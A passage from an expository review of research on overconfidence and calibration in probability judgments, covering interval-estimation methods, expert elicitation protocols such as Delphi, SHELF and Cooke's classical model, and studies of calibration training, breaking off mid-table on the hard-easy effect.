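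*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a 2005 experiment in which Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for 90% ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain. When they later asked the same people how likely those ranges were to contain the true values, the answers were much lower, for example 50%. These lower answers are closer to how often 90% ranges usually contain the truth, which McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv put at about half the time in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. They also found that experts' ranges contained the truth no more often than novices' ranges, because experts centered their ranges closer to the truth but also made them narrower.

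One way to reduce overprecision is to have people judge ranges instead of producing them. In a method that Winman, Hansson and Juslin proposed in 2004, the person states the probability that a given range contains the answer, and the range then widens or narrows until that probability reaches the target. This reduced overprecision, but Haran, Moore and Morewedge point out in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) that people went back to narrow ranges as soon as they had to produce their own.

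### Spreading probability over bins

Haran and colleagues proposed a method called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. The person sees every possible value, divided into bins, and gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. A program then calculates a 90% range. Suppose someone gives 5% to 40–49°F, 15% to 50–59, 40% to 60–69, 30% to 70–79 and 10% to 80–89. The program starts with the most likely bin and adds neighboring bins until it has 85%, from 50 to 79. It needs another 5%, which is half of the 80–89 bin's probability, so the range runs from 50 to about 85.

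The table shows how often 90% ranges contained the truth in the three experiments.

| Quantity | People | One range | Separate bounds | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, in a month | 116 | 29% | – | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents first won election | 334 | 54% | – | 77% |

The first row is weak evidence that bins cure overprecision, because everyone was predicting nearly the same weather. The true temperatures were all between 67 and 73°F, so the 103 forecasts amount to only a few independent tests. In the third experiment, which used 16 presidents, the ranges from bins still fell 13 points short of 90%. They were about twice as wide as the ordinary ranges (36 years versus 18), and their midpoints were no closer to the truth.

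The choice of bins also affects people's answers. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twenty bins instead of ten gave some probability to more bins, but not enough more to make up for the bins being smaller, so their ranges were narrower.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected the wider ranges might come from the task itself. People who see a row of empty bins may feel they should put something in each. Someone who puts 2% in each of six bins they consider impossible has only 88% left for the other bins, so the computed 90% range must cover everything they consider possible, and more.

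To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one study, football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in bins, some gave a 90% range and some did neither. All then said how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the result, and chose between a sure 20 cents and a bet that paid 40 cents if they were right. Across ten similar studies, filling in bins sometimes had no effect but usually made people more confident in their first guess, the opposite of what Hu and Simmons had expected. They concluded that dividing up the probability reinforces what people already believe.

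These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Bins produce wider ranges that contain the truth more often, which is useful to anyone who needs a range, but they don't seem to make people doubt their best guess. Haran and colleagues found some evidence of a deeper change, since people who had used bins later gave ordinary ranges about five years wider. Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this effect in what they considered a cleaner test.

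Part of the remaining overprecision arises because people apparently spread their probability according to how much they think a quantity varies, and hardly adjust for how much they know about it. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked 594 people to spread probability over bins for quantities such as the income of a random household in a particular city. Across the five kinds of quantity, the answers were on average about as spread out as the real values, although for incomes they were clearly narrower. They should have been wider than the real values, because people were also unsure where the middle of the distribution lay. On average, people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. People who were told the median placed their probability more accurately but spread it no more narrowly than the others did, and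 their gap was about 8 points, compared with 11 for the others.

### The equivalent bet test

The equivalent bet test compares a stated probability with a gamble whose odds are known. Suppose a shop owner says she is 90% sure that a delivery will arrive by Friday.

1. Offer her an imaginary choice. In Game A, she wins $1,000 if the delivery arrives by Friday. In Game B, she spins a wheel that is 90% green and wins $1,000 if it stops on green.
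2. She prefers the wheel. She must therefore think the delivery has less than a 90% chance of arriving in time.
3. Reduce the green area to 60%. Now she prefers to bet on the delivery, so her probability is above 60%.
4. Try 80%, where she chooses the wheel, and 70%, where she chooses the delivery. At 75% she doesn't care which game she plays, so 75% is her estimate.

Both games pay the same prize, so her choice should depend only on which one she thinks she is more likely to win. Risk aversion does not distort her answer, for the same reason that paying people in lottery tickets works with scoring rules.

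The test also works for ranges, with Game A paying out if the true value is inside the range. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes a commercial course that teaches this test. Participants are told that most people who test a 90% range this way prefer the wheel, and then don't widen the range enough. They are therefore advised to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it for as long as they prefer Game A.

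The test gives too low a probability when a person chooses the wheel too often, as many people will because they prefer known odds to unknown ones even without reason to think the known odds are better. The shop owner may also want the money more if the delivery fails, which would distort the choice. The test only matches a number to a person's willingness to bet, so it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs. The course combines the test with feedback and other techniques, so its results can't show how much the test itself contributes.

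### The premortem and considering alternatives

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised for project teams, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. To apply this to a probability, people assume that their judgment is wrong and list plausible reasons. The shop owner might think of a strike, a customs delay or an order form with the wrong address, and lower her estimate from 75% to 65%.

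Some evidence supports asking people to consider why they might be wrong before they state their confidence. In a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people chose between two answers, and those who first had to consider evidence against their answer reported lower confidence. Hu and Simmons list several later studies in which explicit instructions to consider other possibilities reduced overconfidence or improved accuracy.

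Other attempts have failed. Kelly and Mandel write that techniques which encourage people to consider alternatives to their best guess "have not received much support", citing the 2020 study of how people construct ranges. Hu and Simmons tried to lower people's confidence in three of their own studies, and every intervention either had no effect or backfired. This may be because people who look for reasons to doubt an answer and find only weak ones can end up more confident than before.

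A premortem can lower people's confidence without improving their calibration. Suppose it takes ten percentage points off every estimate. This corrects someone whose 90% claims are true 80% of the time, but worsens the calibration of someone whose 90% claims are true 90% of the time. People need a record of their past judgments to know which case applies to them.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Organizations that need probabilities from several experts often follow a written protocol. One such protocol is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a study by Campbell in which 20 security practitioners went through three rounds to agree on the main problems in defending against social engineering (attacks that trick people).

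Anonymity keeps a senior expert from dominating, and a summary can alert someone who has misread a question. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a review of draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the repeated rounds as a way to improve calibration and reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one thinks of. However, the method doesn't check whether this happens. Experts can converge because they have learned something or because they would rather not stand out. In the second case, a narrow spread of answers makes the group look more certain than it should. The cybersecurity review concludes that Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". The same limit applies when language models play the experts, as in *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

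The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on a trained facilitator. Experts first make private judgments, then discuss them, and finally agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. They can give their judgments by placing chips in bins (the roulette method) or by naming values such as the median. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of expert judgment in clinical trials, found that more than half of the publications used some version of SHELF. It also found that it is not uncommon for experts who fill in questionnaires alone to answer on the wrong scale. A facilitator can correct such errors and show experts what their numbers imply, but cannot tell whether the final distribution is too narrow.

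IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it to estimate the risks of AI systems. Each expert studies the material and writes down a private estimate with reasons. The group then discusses where the estimates differ, and each expert privately makes a second estimate. The experts don't have to agree or change their minds, and the organizers combine the second estimates mathematically.

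IDEA also changes the form of the question, which measurably affects calibration. Experts give a lowest realistic value, a highest realistic value and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the range contains the truth. People are better at judging a range they have already made than at making one to fit a given confidence level. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which 80% ranges from this four-step question contained the truth 68% of the time. That is still overconfident by 12 points, but the researchers considered it a substantial improvement on previous studies.

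Few comparisons show which protocol gives the best-calibrated results. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, from the health economics research society ISPOR, matches protocols to types of decision but makes no specific recommendations on practice. Use of structured protocols is also limited. *Are We SEEing It Yet?* (2025) examined companies' 2022–2025 submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, and found only five that used a structured protocol to supply input values.

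### Cooke's classical model

Unlike the other three protocols, Roger Cooke's classical model measures each expert's calibration. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer test questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. In a study of food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

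For each question, the expert gives a value with a 5% chance of being above the truth, a median, and a value with a 95% chance of being above it. These divide the scale into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. With *N* test questions, *s*ₖ for the share of answers that fell in part *k* and *p*ₖ for the share that should have, the analyst calculates

2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ).

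This is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, according to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows the formula's results for four experts with ten test questions each.

| Answers in the four parts | Answers inside the 90% range | Calibration score |
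|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 | 0.83 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 8 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 0.002 |

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, use the first two cases as a warning. The experts gave identical ranges, and the second scored lower only because four of the medians were exactly right, which put those answers in a different part of the scale. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold, usually 0.05, as good. The third expert passes even though the 90% ranges missed four of ten answers, which shows how little ten questions can establish. Hanea and Nane recommend using at least 15 questions.

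An expert could pass the calibration test by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains all the experts' values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If the expert's part *k* takes up a share *r*ₖ of that extended range, the information score for the question is Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ), and the analyst averages this over the questions. If the extended range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.22, while one who gives 5, 25 and 45, a range twice as wide, scores 0.61.

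Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. Suppose one expert scores 0.83 for calibration and 0.61 for information, and another scores 0.10 and 1.22. The products are 0.51 and 0.12, so the first expert gets 81% of the weight despite having half the information score.

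The weights apply to whole distributions. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges instead can give absurd results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The average is 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks likely. In the salmonella example, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true value of 200. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) argues that adding experts makes the average of single-number forecasts worse, because some of the errors are enormous, but improves the calibration of combined distributions.

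Experts' answers to the test questions show that many are badly calibrated. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 scored below 0.05 on calibration. Cooke and colleagues found about the same share among 530 experts in later studies.

### Does weighting experts work on new questions?

An analyst who sets experts' weights to fit the test questions will naturally get good results on those questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of 33 studies when the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge them. The decision analyst Robert Clemen had questioned in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) whether the advantage would hold on other questions.

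The answers to the questions of real interest are seldom known soon enough to settle this. Cooke and colleagues therefore set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the results on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting had a better combined score for calibration and information than equal weighting in 42 of 49 studies. The gain came entirely from information, as the average calibration score was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Performance weighting gave narrower distributions that were slightly less well calibrated, which is a good trade for many decisions.

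Each test was also very small, since a study with ten questions leaves only two for scoring. The weights were unstable too. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 splits, and seven of those eight received no weight in some splits and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

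They also tested whether differences between experts were noise. For each study, they randomly shuffled the experts' answers to each question among the panel 1,000 times, so that each artificial "expert" was a mixture of real ones. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have been above 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others within a set of test questions. It doesn't show that the same people are better on the questions of real interest, which are often about the distant future or quantities that nobody has measured.

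Clemen also objected that an expert might gain by answering a single question dishonestly, because the calibration score judges a whole set of answers. The score is not a proper scoring rule, and Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, defends the weights as proper only in the limit of many questions.

A more recent criticism is that test questions can share a cause, as when several ask about the same economic indicator in different regions, so one surprise can make a well-calibrated expert miss on all of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which up to 68% of calibrated experts failed under the usual score, when only 5% should have. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions in three social-science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.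 Some experts who failed in published studies may therefore have been better calibrated than their scores suggest. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but they depend on an estimate of how closely the questions are related.

### Words and numbers

All of these methods produce numbers, but many experts prefer words, which can hide disagreement about how likely something is. In a 1964 essay, Sherman Kent of the CIA recalled that he and his colleagues had agreed on a report calling a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked what odds each of them had in mind, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

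A word such as "likely" also hides differences that the forecaster can see. Suppose an analyst can tell 65% claims from 85% claims and is calibrated at both levels, but calls them all "likely", which readers take to mean 75%. If the two kinds are equally common, the average Brier loss rises by only 0.01, from 0.1775 to 0.1875. But a reader who should act only when the probability is above 80% can't tell which claims to act on. Nobody can score the analyst without first deciding what number "likely" stands for, so the analyst can't learn from the record.

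People usually defend using words instead of numbers by arguing that a number suggests precision the judge doesn't have. This argument has some merit. If someone gives a 90% range, but says there is a 50% chance it contains the answer when asked about that same range, they probably had no exact degree of belief before the question and made up the number to answer it. The proof that a scoring rule is proper assumes that the person already has such a belief to report.

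A rough belief still rules out many numbers. Someone taking the equivalent bet test might choose to bet on the delivery over a 50% wheel, and on an 80% wheel over the delivery, but be unable to choose when the wheel's chance of winning is between 60% and 70%. "Between 60% and 70%" is an honest answer, and it is far more informative than "likely". If a decision or a score needs one number, they can give 65%. Doing so adds no knowledge, but it commits them to an estimate that others can compare, combine and check.

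Such numbers are valuable only if someone checks them. Cooke and colleagues recall that the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted numerical probabilities from its experts in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them.

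## Training people to be calibrated

Checking people's probabilities against the answers also makes it possible to train them. In calibration training, people give probabilities for many claims, see how often the claims they gave each probability were true, and try again with new claims.

### What happens in a session

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, ran two-hour sessions for 84 psychology students who knew little about art. Students who received calibration feedback went through four steps.

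1. An experimenter explained calibration for about ten minutes, using example graphs.
2. The student saw 100 slides of artworks, at five a minute. For each one, the student chose between two periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance, by circling the probability that the work came from the later period.
3. An experimenter plotted the student's own calibration curve and spent two to five minutes explaining it, with particular emphasis on avoiding extreme probabilities where they weren't justified. The student repeated the advice and kept the graph.
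4. The student judged 100 new slides.

Researchers distinguish several kinds of feedback. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 90% chance of having pneumonia. Telling her that the patient did have pneumonia is outcome feedback. Telling her that only 70% of the diagnoses she was 90% sure of have been right is performance feedback. Teaching her that a high fever is associated with pneumonia gives her information about the subject itself, which Stone and Opel call environmental feedback.

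### Most of the learning comes early

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes the classic experiment, in which people answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, they saw their calibration curves and scores and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

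Lichtenstein and Fischhoff explained in their later study of probability experts that the trainees never learned which of their answers were right. The trainees therefore could not have improved by memorizing facts. However, the two experiments had only 24 trainees in total, and about a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

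Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared several kinds of feedback. People made 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions, and received feedback before each of the last three. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration and reduced their tendency to overestimate the probability of events. The improvement came in a single step between the second and third sessions, after they had received feedback twice.

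The smaller number of forecasts may explain the delay. If someone spreads 55 forecasts evenly over five probability levels, each level has 11. At the 80% level, the standard error is then 12 percentage points, so the forecaster can easily blame a poor result on bad luck. With 200 judgments spread the same way, the standard error is about 6 points.

Outcome feedback had very little effect in Benson and Önkal's experiment. People who see only a series of results have to group and count them to find a pattern. But Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found that calibration improved in all their groups of stock-price forecasters, including the one given only simple outcome feedback. Because every group improved, practice may have contributed as much as the feedback did.

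Some of the improvement in such experiments may also come from how people use the scale. Benson and Önkal found that performance feedback led people to switch from numbers such as 73% to rounder ones such as 70%. Those who received calibration feedback also used fewer different numbers. This puts more forecasts in each group, which lowers the measured miscalibration even if the judgments are no better. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who received feedback on their discrimination also used fewer numbers but performed much like those who received only outcome feedback.

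### Teaching the subject has a different effect

People who learn more about a subject can look better calibrated simply because the questions have become easier for them. Stone and Opel describe a 1977 experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to tell European from American handwriting. The trained group got 71% of its answers right, compared with 51% for an untrained group, and was better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the better calibration to the task being easier after training, since overconfidence usually shrinks as questions get easier.

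Stone and Opel used equal numbers of easy and hard slides to separate the two effects. One group received feedback on its calibration. Another attended a 30-minute art history lecture and practiced on 20 of the slides it had already seen. A third group did an unrelated task. The table shows each group's average overconfidence in percentage points, with underconfidence as a negative number.

| Group | Hard slides, before | Hard slides, after | Easy slides, before | Easy slides, after |
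|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 | 10.6 | 4.2 | −2.2 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 | 18.4 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Neither | 18.8 | 16.8 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

The feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides, where the share of right answers rose from 57% to 71%. It also made students more confident, even on the easy slides, where their accuracy rose by only about 7 points and their confidence by about 14.

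Students who attended the lecture still had a better Brier score on the hard slides afterward (0.233) than those who received calibration feedback (0.259). Studying the subject may therefore improve forecasts overall more than calibration training does. Someone who has to rely on a forecaster's stated 90% has reason to want the forecaster to have both subject knowledge and calibration training.

The feedback group's slight underconfidence on easy slides suggests that these students lowered their probabilities on all slides. Their score on a broader measure of calibration, the miscalibration term of the Brier score, also improved on the hard slides, but the improvement was not significantly larger than the change in the untrained group. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that feedback makes people more cautious overall than that it teaches them to recognize when caution is warranted.

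Stone and Opel also discuss a 1988 experiment by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod that is closer to open-ended judgment. People wrote their own answers to general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each was right. Performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. People left more than a third of the questions blank, so the researchers had few judgments from each person. Stone and Opel suspect that the feedback only led people to use more distinct probabilities, which by itself raises measured discrimination. The experiment leaves open whether calibration training works when people write their own answers.

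### An hour of training before months of forecasting

The Good Judgment Project tested the effects of training over a much longer period. This research team recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. A typical question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. The team randomly chose some volunteers to take an online course of no more than an hour, and these volunteers then made forecasts for about nine months.

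The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average different opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution, and gave them a short test with feedback. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%.

The reason for these gains is less certain. In the first year, another group improved by 11% after a different course, which taught them to examine assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often that year, and people who revised more often tended to score better. The training may therefore have worked partly by making people put more effort into each question.

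*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined calibration in nearly 500,000 forecasts made by 2,860 people during the competition's first three years. The study compared the probability people gave to the outcome they considered most likely with how often that outcome happened. Some people worked alone, while others shared information and criticized one another's reasoning in online teams of about 15.

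| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, mostly by lowering their confidence. Working in a team mainly made people more accurate. Neither benefit faded during the year. Calibration improved between the start and end of a tournament year, but people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one.

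Even these forecasters were overconfident when they claimed certainty. Events they gave a 100% chance happened only 84% of the time, while events they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time. Moore and colleagues suggest that some people made bold bets soon after a question opened, hoping for an exceptional score. The project displayed rankings of forecasters, which may have encouraged this, since a contest can reward exaggerated probabilities even when it uses a proper scoring rule.

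### Two minutes of reading

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found much greater overconfidence among 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. The officials were studying at four institutions, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. Each gave probabilities for 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 judgments in all.

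Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have received by answering 50% to everything. They had useful knowledge, because the statements they considered more likely were more often true, but overconfidence hurt their scores more than that knowledge helped. Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement.

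Officials could take only one survey each, so Friedman could not give them feedback and test them again. Instead, a randomly chosen group began by reading about earlier participants' mistakes. They saw a calibration curve and read that almost everyone would have done better by being less certain. This took an average of two minutes. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read the material. Lower certainty accounted for 91% of the improvement.

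A simple warning can help this much because the officials' bias was so large. If an official gives 90% to statements that are true 57% of the time, the expected Brier loss is about 0.35. Saying 70% instead would reduce it to 0.26, close to the 0.25 expected from the calibrated answer of 57%. But for someone whose 90% claims are true 90% of the time, saying 70% would raise the expected loss from 0.09 to 0.13.

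Friedman advises officials to treat outcomes they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%. This would worsen the calibration of some professionals, who are already underconfident. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes that found systematic underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit.

Officials who read the two-minute text still scored worse than they would have by always saying 50%. They answered the survey immediately after reading it, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would have lasted a week.

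Most of the statements were about current facts, but Friedman also included forecasts, which he scored after the events. He found that officials were even more overconfident about the forecasts. The forecasts may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that people judge the future worse than the present.

Officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of percentages. In some surveys, a randomly selected group chose from the standard terms used in US intelligence reports. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those they said had a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The officials' errors therefore didn't come only from having to use unfamiliar numbers.

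The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they saw. To test this, Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and they exceeded 100% for 244 of the questions. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities together, which addresses this bias more directly than a general warning about overconfidence.

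### Training that made no difference

*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, on a form of training meant to reach many people without an experienced instructor. Participants decided which of two urban areas had the larger population and said how confident they were. People in one group learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. People in a second group also received a score after each question and learned after each block whether they were over- or underconfident. The score was a version of the logarithmic score meant to be easier to understand.

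Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve more than others.

An automated course can apparently help in some conditions. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) tested an app on 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took under 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence. The authors describe the study as exploratory, and their analysis relied on matching students with similar characteristics, so it is weaker evidence than Martin and Mandel's two larger experiments.

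### Commercial courses

Companies that sell calibration training report much better results. Douglas Hubbard, whose firm has trained more than 1,000 people, says that 80% of participants are ideally calibrated after the fifth exercise in a half-day workshop. Another 10% improve but don't reach that standard, and the remaining 10% don't improve significantly.

The 80% figure depends on how strict the test is. Hubbard rightly allows for chance, but on a short test this allowance lets many poorly calibrated people pass. Suppose a test asks for 20 ranges at 90% confidence, and people fail only if a perfectly calibrated person would have less than a 5% chance of scoring that low. The pass mark is then 16 out of 20. Someone whose ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time would pass about 63% of the time.

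In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment* (2013), Goldenson and Stoddard describe similar training they ran at Carnegie Mellon University, using some of Hubbard's questions, in sessions of two and a half to three hours. Fourteen people answered four sets of 20 general-knowledge questions and discussed the answers after each set. The median participant's 90% ranges contained the truth 40% of the time in the first set and 80% in the last, still ten points short of the target.

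People also widened their ranges, from a median of 50% of the true value to 83%, which is a sensible response to overprecision. Another part of the study asked 29 people about software projects, such as how many lines of code a program contained. The share of ranges containing the truth rose from 10% to 70% over three sets of ten questions. However, the later sets came with more background and data about comparable projects, so the improvement may not be due to training alone.

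An earlier experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa also found a partial improvement. Harvard business students gave 98% ranges, which should miss the true value only 2% of the time. Their ranges missed it 41% of the time before feedback and 23% afterward. Hubbard's course may be better than the training in these experiments, or his workshops may attract more capable people, but we can't tell which from his percentages alone.

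The forum post *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?* reports that Hubbard, when asked for published evidence that practice on trivia improves forecasts of more serious matters, recommended his own book, a Wikipedia page and the popular book *Superforecasting*. However, independent research by Kelly and Mandel found that a commercial course improved intelligence analysts' judgments.

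Good Judgment (2023), a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, advertises a gain in accuracy, rather than calibration, among people who took its two-day workshop. Their forecasts on the company's public forecasting website were 8% worse than the crowd's before the workshop and 9% better afterward. The company reports no comparison with similar people who didn't attend, and the questions differed before and after. Participants also made more than four times as many forecasts after the workshop (6,989, compared with 1,563), so some of the improvement could come from practice or greater effort.

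### Why the results differ

Training has the most room to help people who start out very overconfident. Friedman's officials were so overconfident that almost any reduction in certainty improved their scores. Martin and Mandel's participants may have had less to correct. In the 1980 study of probability experts, untrained people were only about 6 points overconfident on a test made up largely of questions about which of two places had more people. But a small starting bias can't fully explain Martin and Mandel's result, because training helped even in the Good Judgment Project, where untrained forecasters working alone were only about 4 points overconfident.

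The advice that comes with the feedback may matter too. Stone and Opel's students heard what to change and had to repeat it, while Friedman's officials read that almost everyone should be less certain. Martin and Mandel's participants learned whether they were overconfident, but they also saw a score after every question. Such scores can mislead people, because someone who says 95% and is right three times out of four will usually score better than if they had said 75%. The occasional large penalty outweighs those small gains, but people may not notice this while answering.

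Individual feedback is useful mainly when people make different mistakes. Friedman's officials improved without seeing their own results because nearly all of them erred in the same direction.

Motivation may also help explain the differences, but these experiments didn't test it separately. Many of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers spent several hours a week on their forecasts, so they had the time and the desire to apply what they learned. A course that works for them may do less for employees whose managers told them to attend.

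The choice of practice questions can cause a further problem. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that even a person with perfectly reasonable beliefs shouldn't always expect to look calibrated. Suppose a jar is equally likely to contain 80% or 20% red beads. Someone must give the probability of red for each of 100 draws, putting the bead back each time, without seeing any of the results. The right answer is 50% every time, yet the share of red beads drawn will be close to either 80% or 20%.

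Feedback on those draws would show which jar it was but wouldn't help with the next jar. Kadane and Lichtenstein therefore suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced, although they doubt that the problem invalidates the widespread findings of overconfidence. The objection is weak for trivia questions with unrelated answers but much stronger for a set of forecasts that all depend on one election.

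## Whether people's calibration carries over to new questions

People train their calibration on trivia, slides of artworks or football games, but they and their employers usually want good probabilities for other questions, such as whether a supplier will go bankrupt. Whether the training helps with those questions depends on what people learn from it.

People may learn to monitor their own knowledge, noticing when an answer rests on solid memory and when it is little better than a guess. They will then raise some probabilities and lower others, and the skill should carry over to new subjects. Or they may only learn to give lower numbers, which Kelly and Mandel call a bias shift. That improves the calibration of people who are overconfident but worsens it for those who aren't.

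Suppose a quiz has equal numbers of hard and easy questions. A player gets 60% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right, but states 75% confidence on every hard question and 85% on every easy one.

| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 60% | 90% |
| Stated probability before training | 75% | 85% |
| After cutting every estimate by ten points | 65% | 75% |
| After learning to monitor better | 62% | 89% |

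The ten-point cut reduces the player's overconfidence on hard questions from 15 points to 5, but increases underconfidence on easy questions from 5 points to 15. The average Brier loss falls by 0.02 on hard questions and rises by 0.02 on easy ones, so the player gains nothing overall. A researcher who tested only hard questions would report that the training had worked.

### Why overconfidence depends on difficulty

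The player's errors fit the hard-easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Baranski and Petrusic found the same pattern in visual judgments, so it isn't limited to general knowledge.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff examined the effect in their 1980 study of probability experts. The eight experts were Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, two of their research assistants and four other psychologists who had studied how people assess probabilities. Another 15 people had received calibration training three months to a year earlier, and 12 had received none. All 35 answered 500 two-choice questions about populations, distances and the order of historical events.

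Earlier researchers had often classed a question as hard if many people in the experiment got it wrong. This exaggerates the hard-easy effect, because a run of unlucky guesses makes a question look hard and also makes the people who answered it look overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided the problem by judging difficulty from the ratio of the two numbers each question asked people to compare. It is easy to say which of two cities is larger, for example, if one has ten times as many people as the other. They classed the 250 questions with the largest ratios as easy. People got 81% of these right, compared with 58% of the hard ones.

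| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
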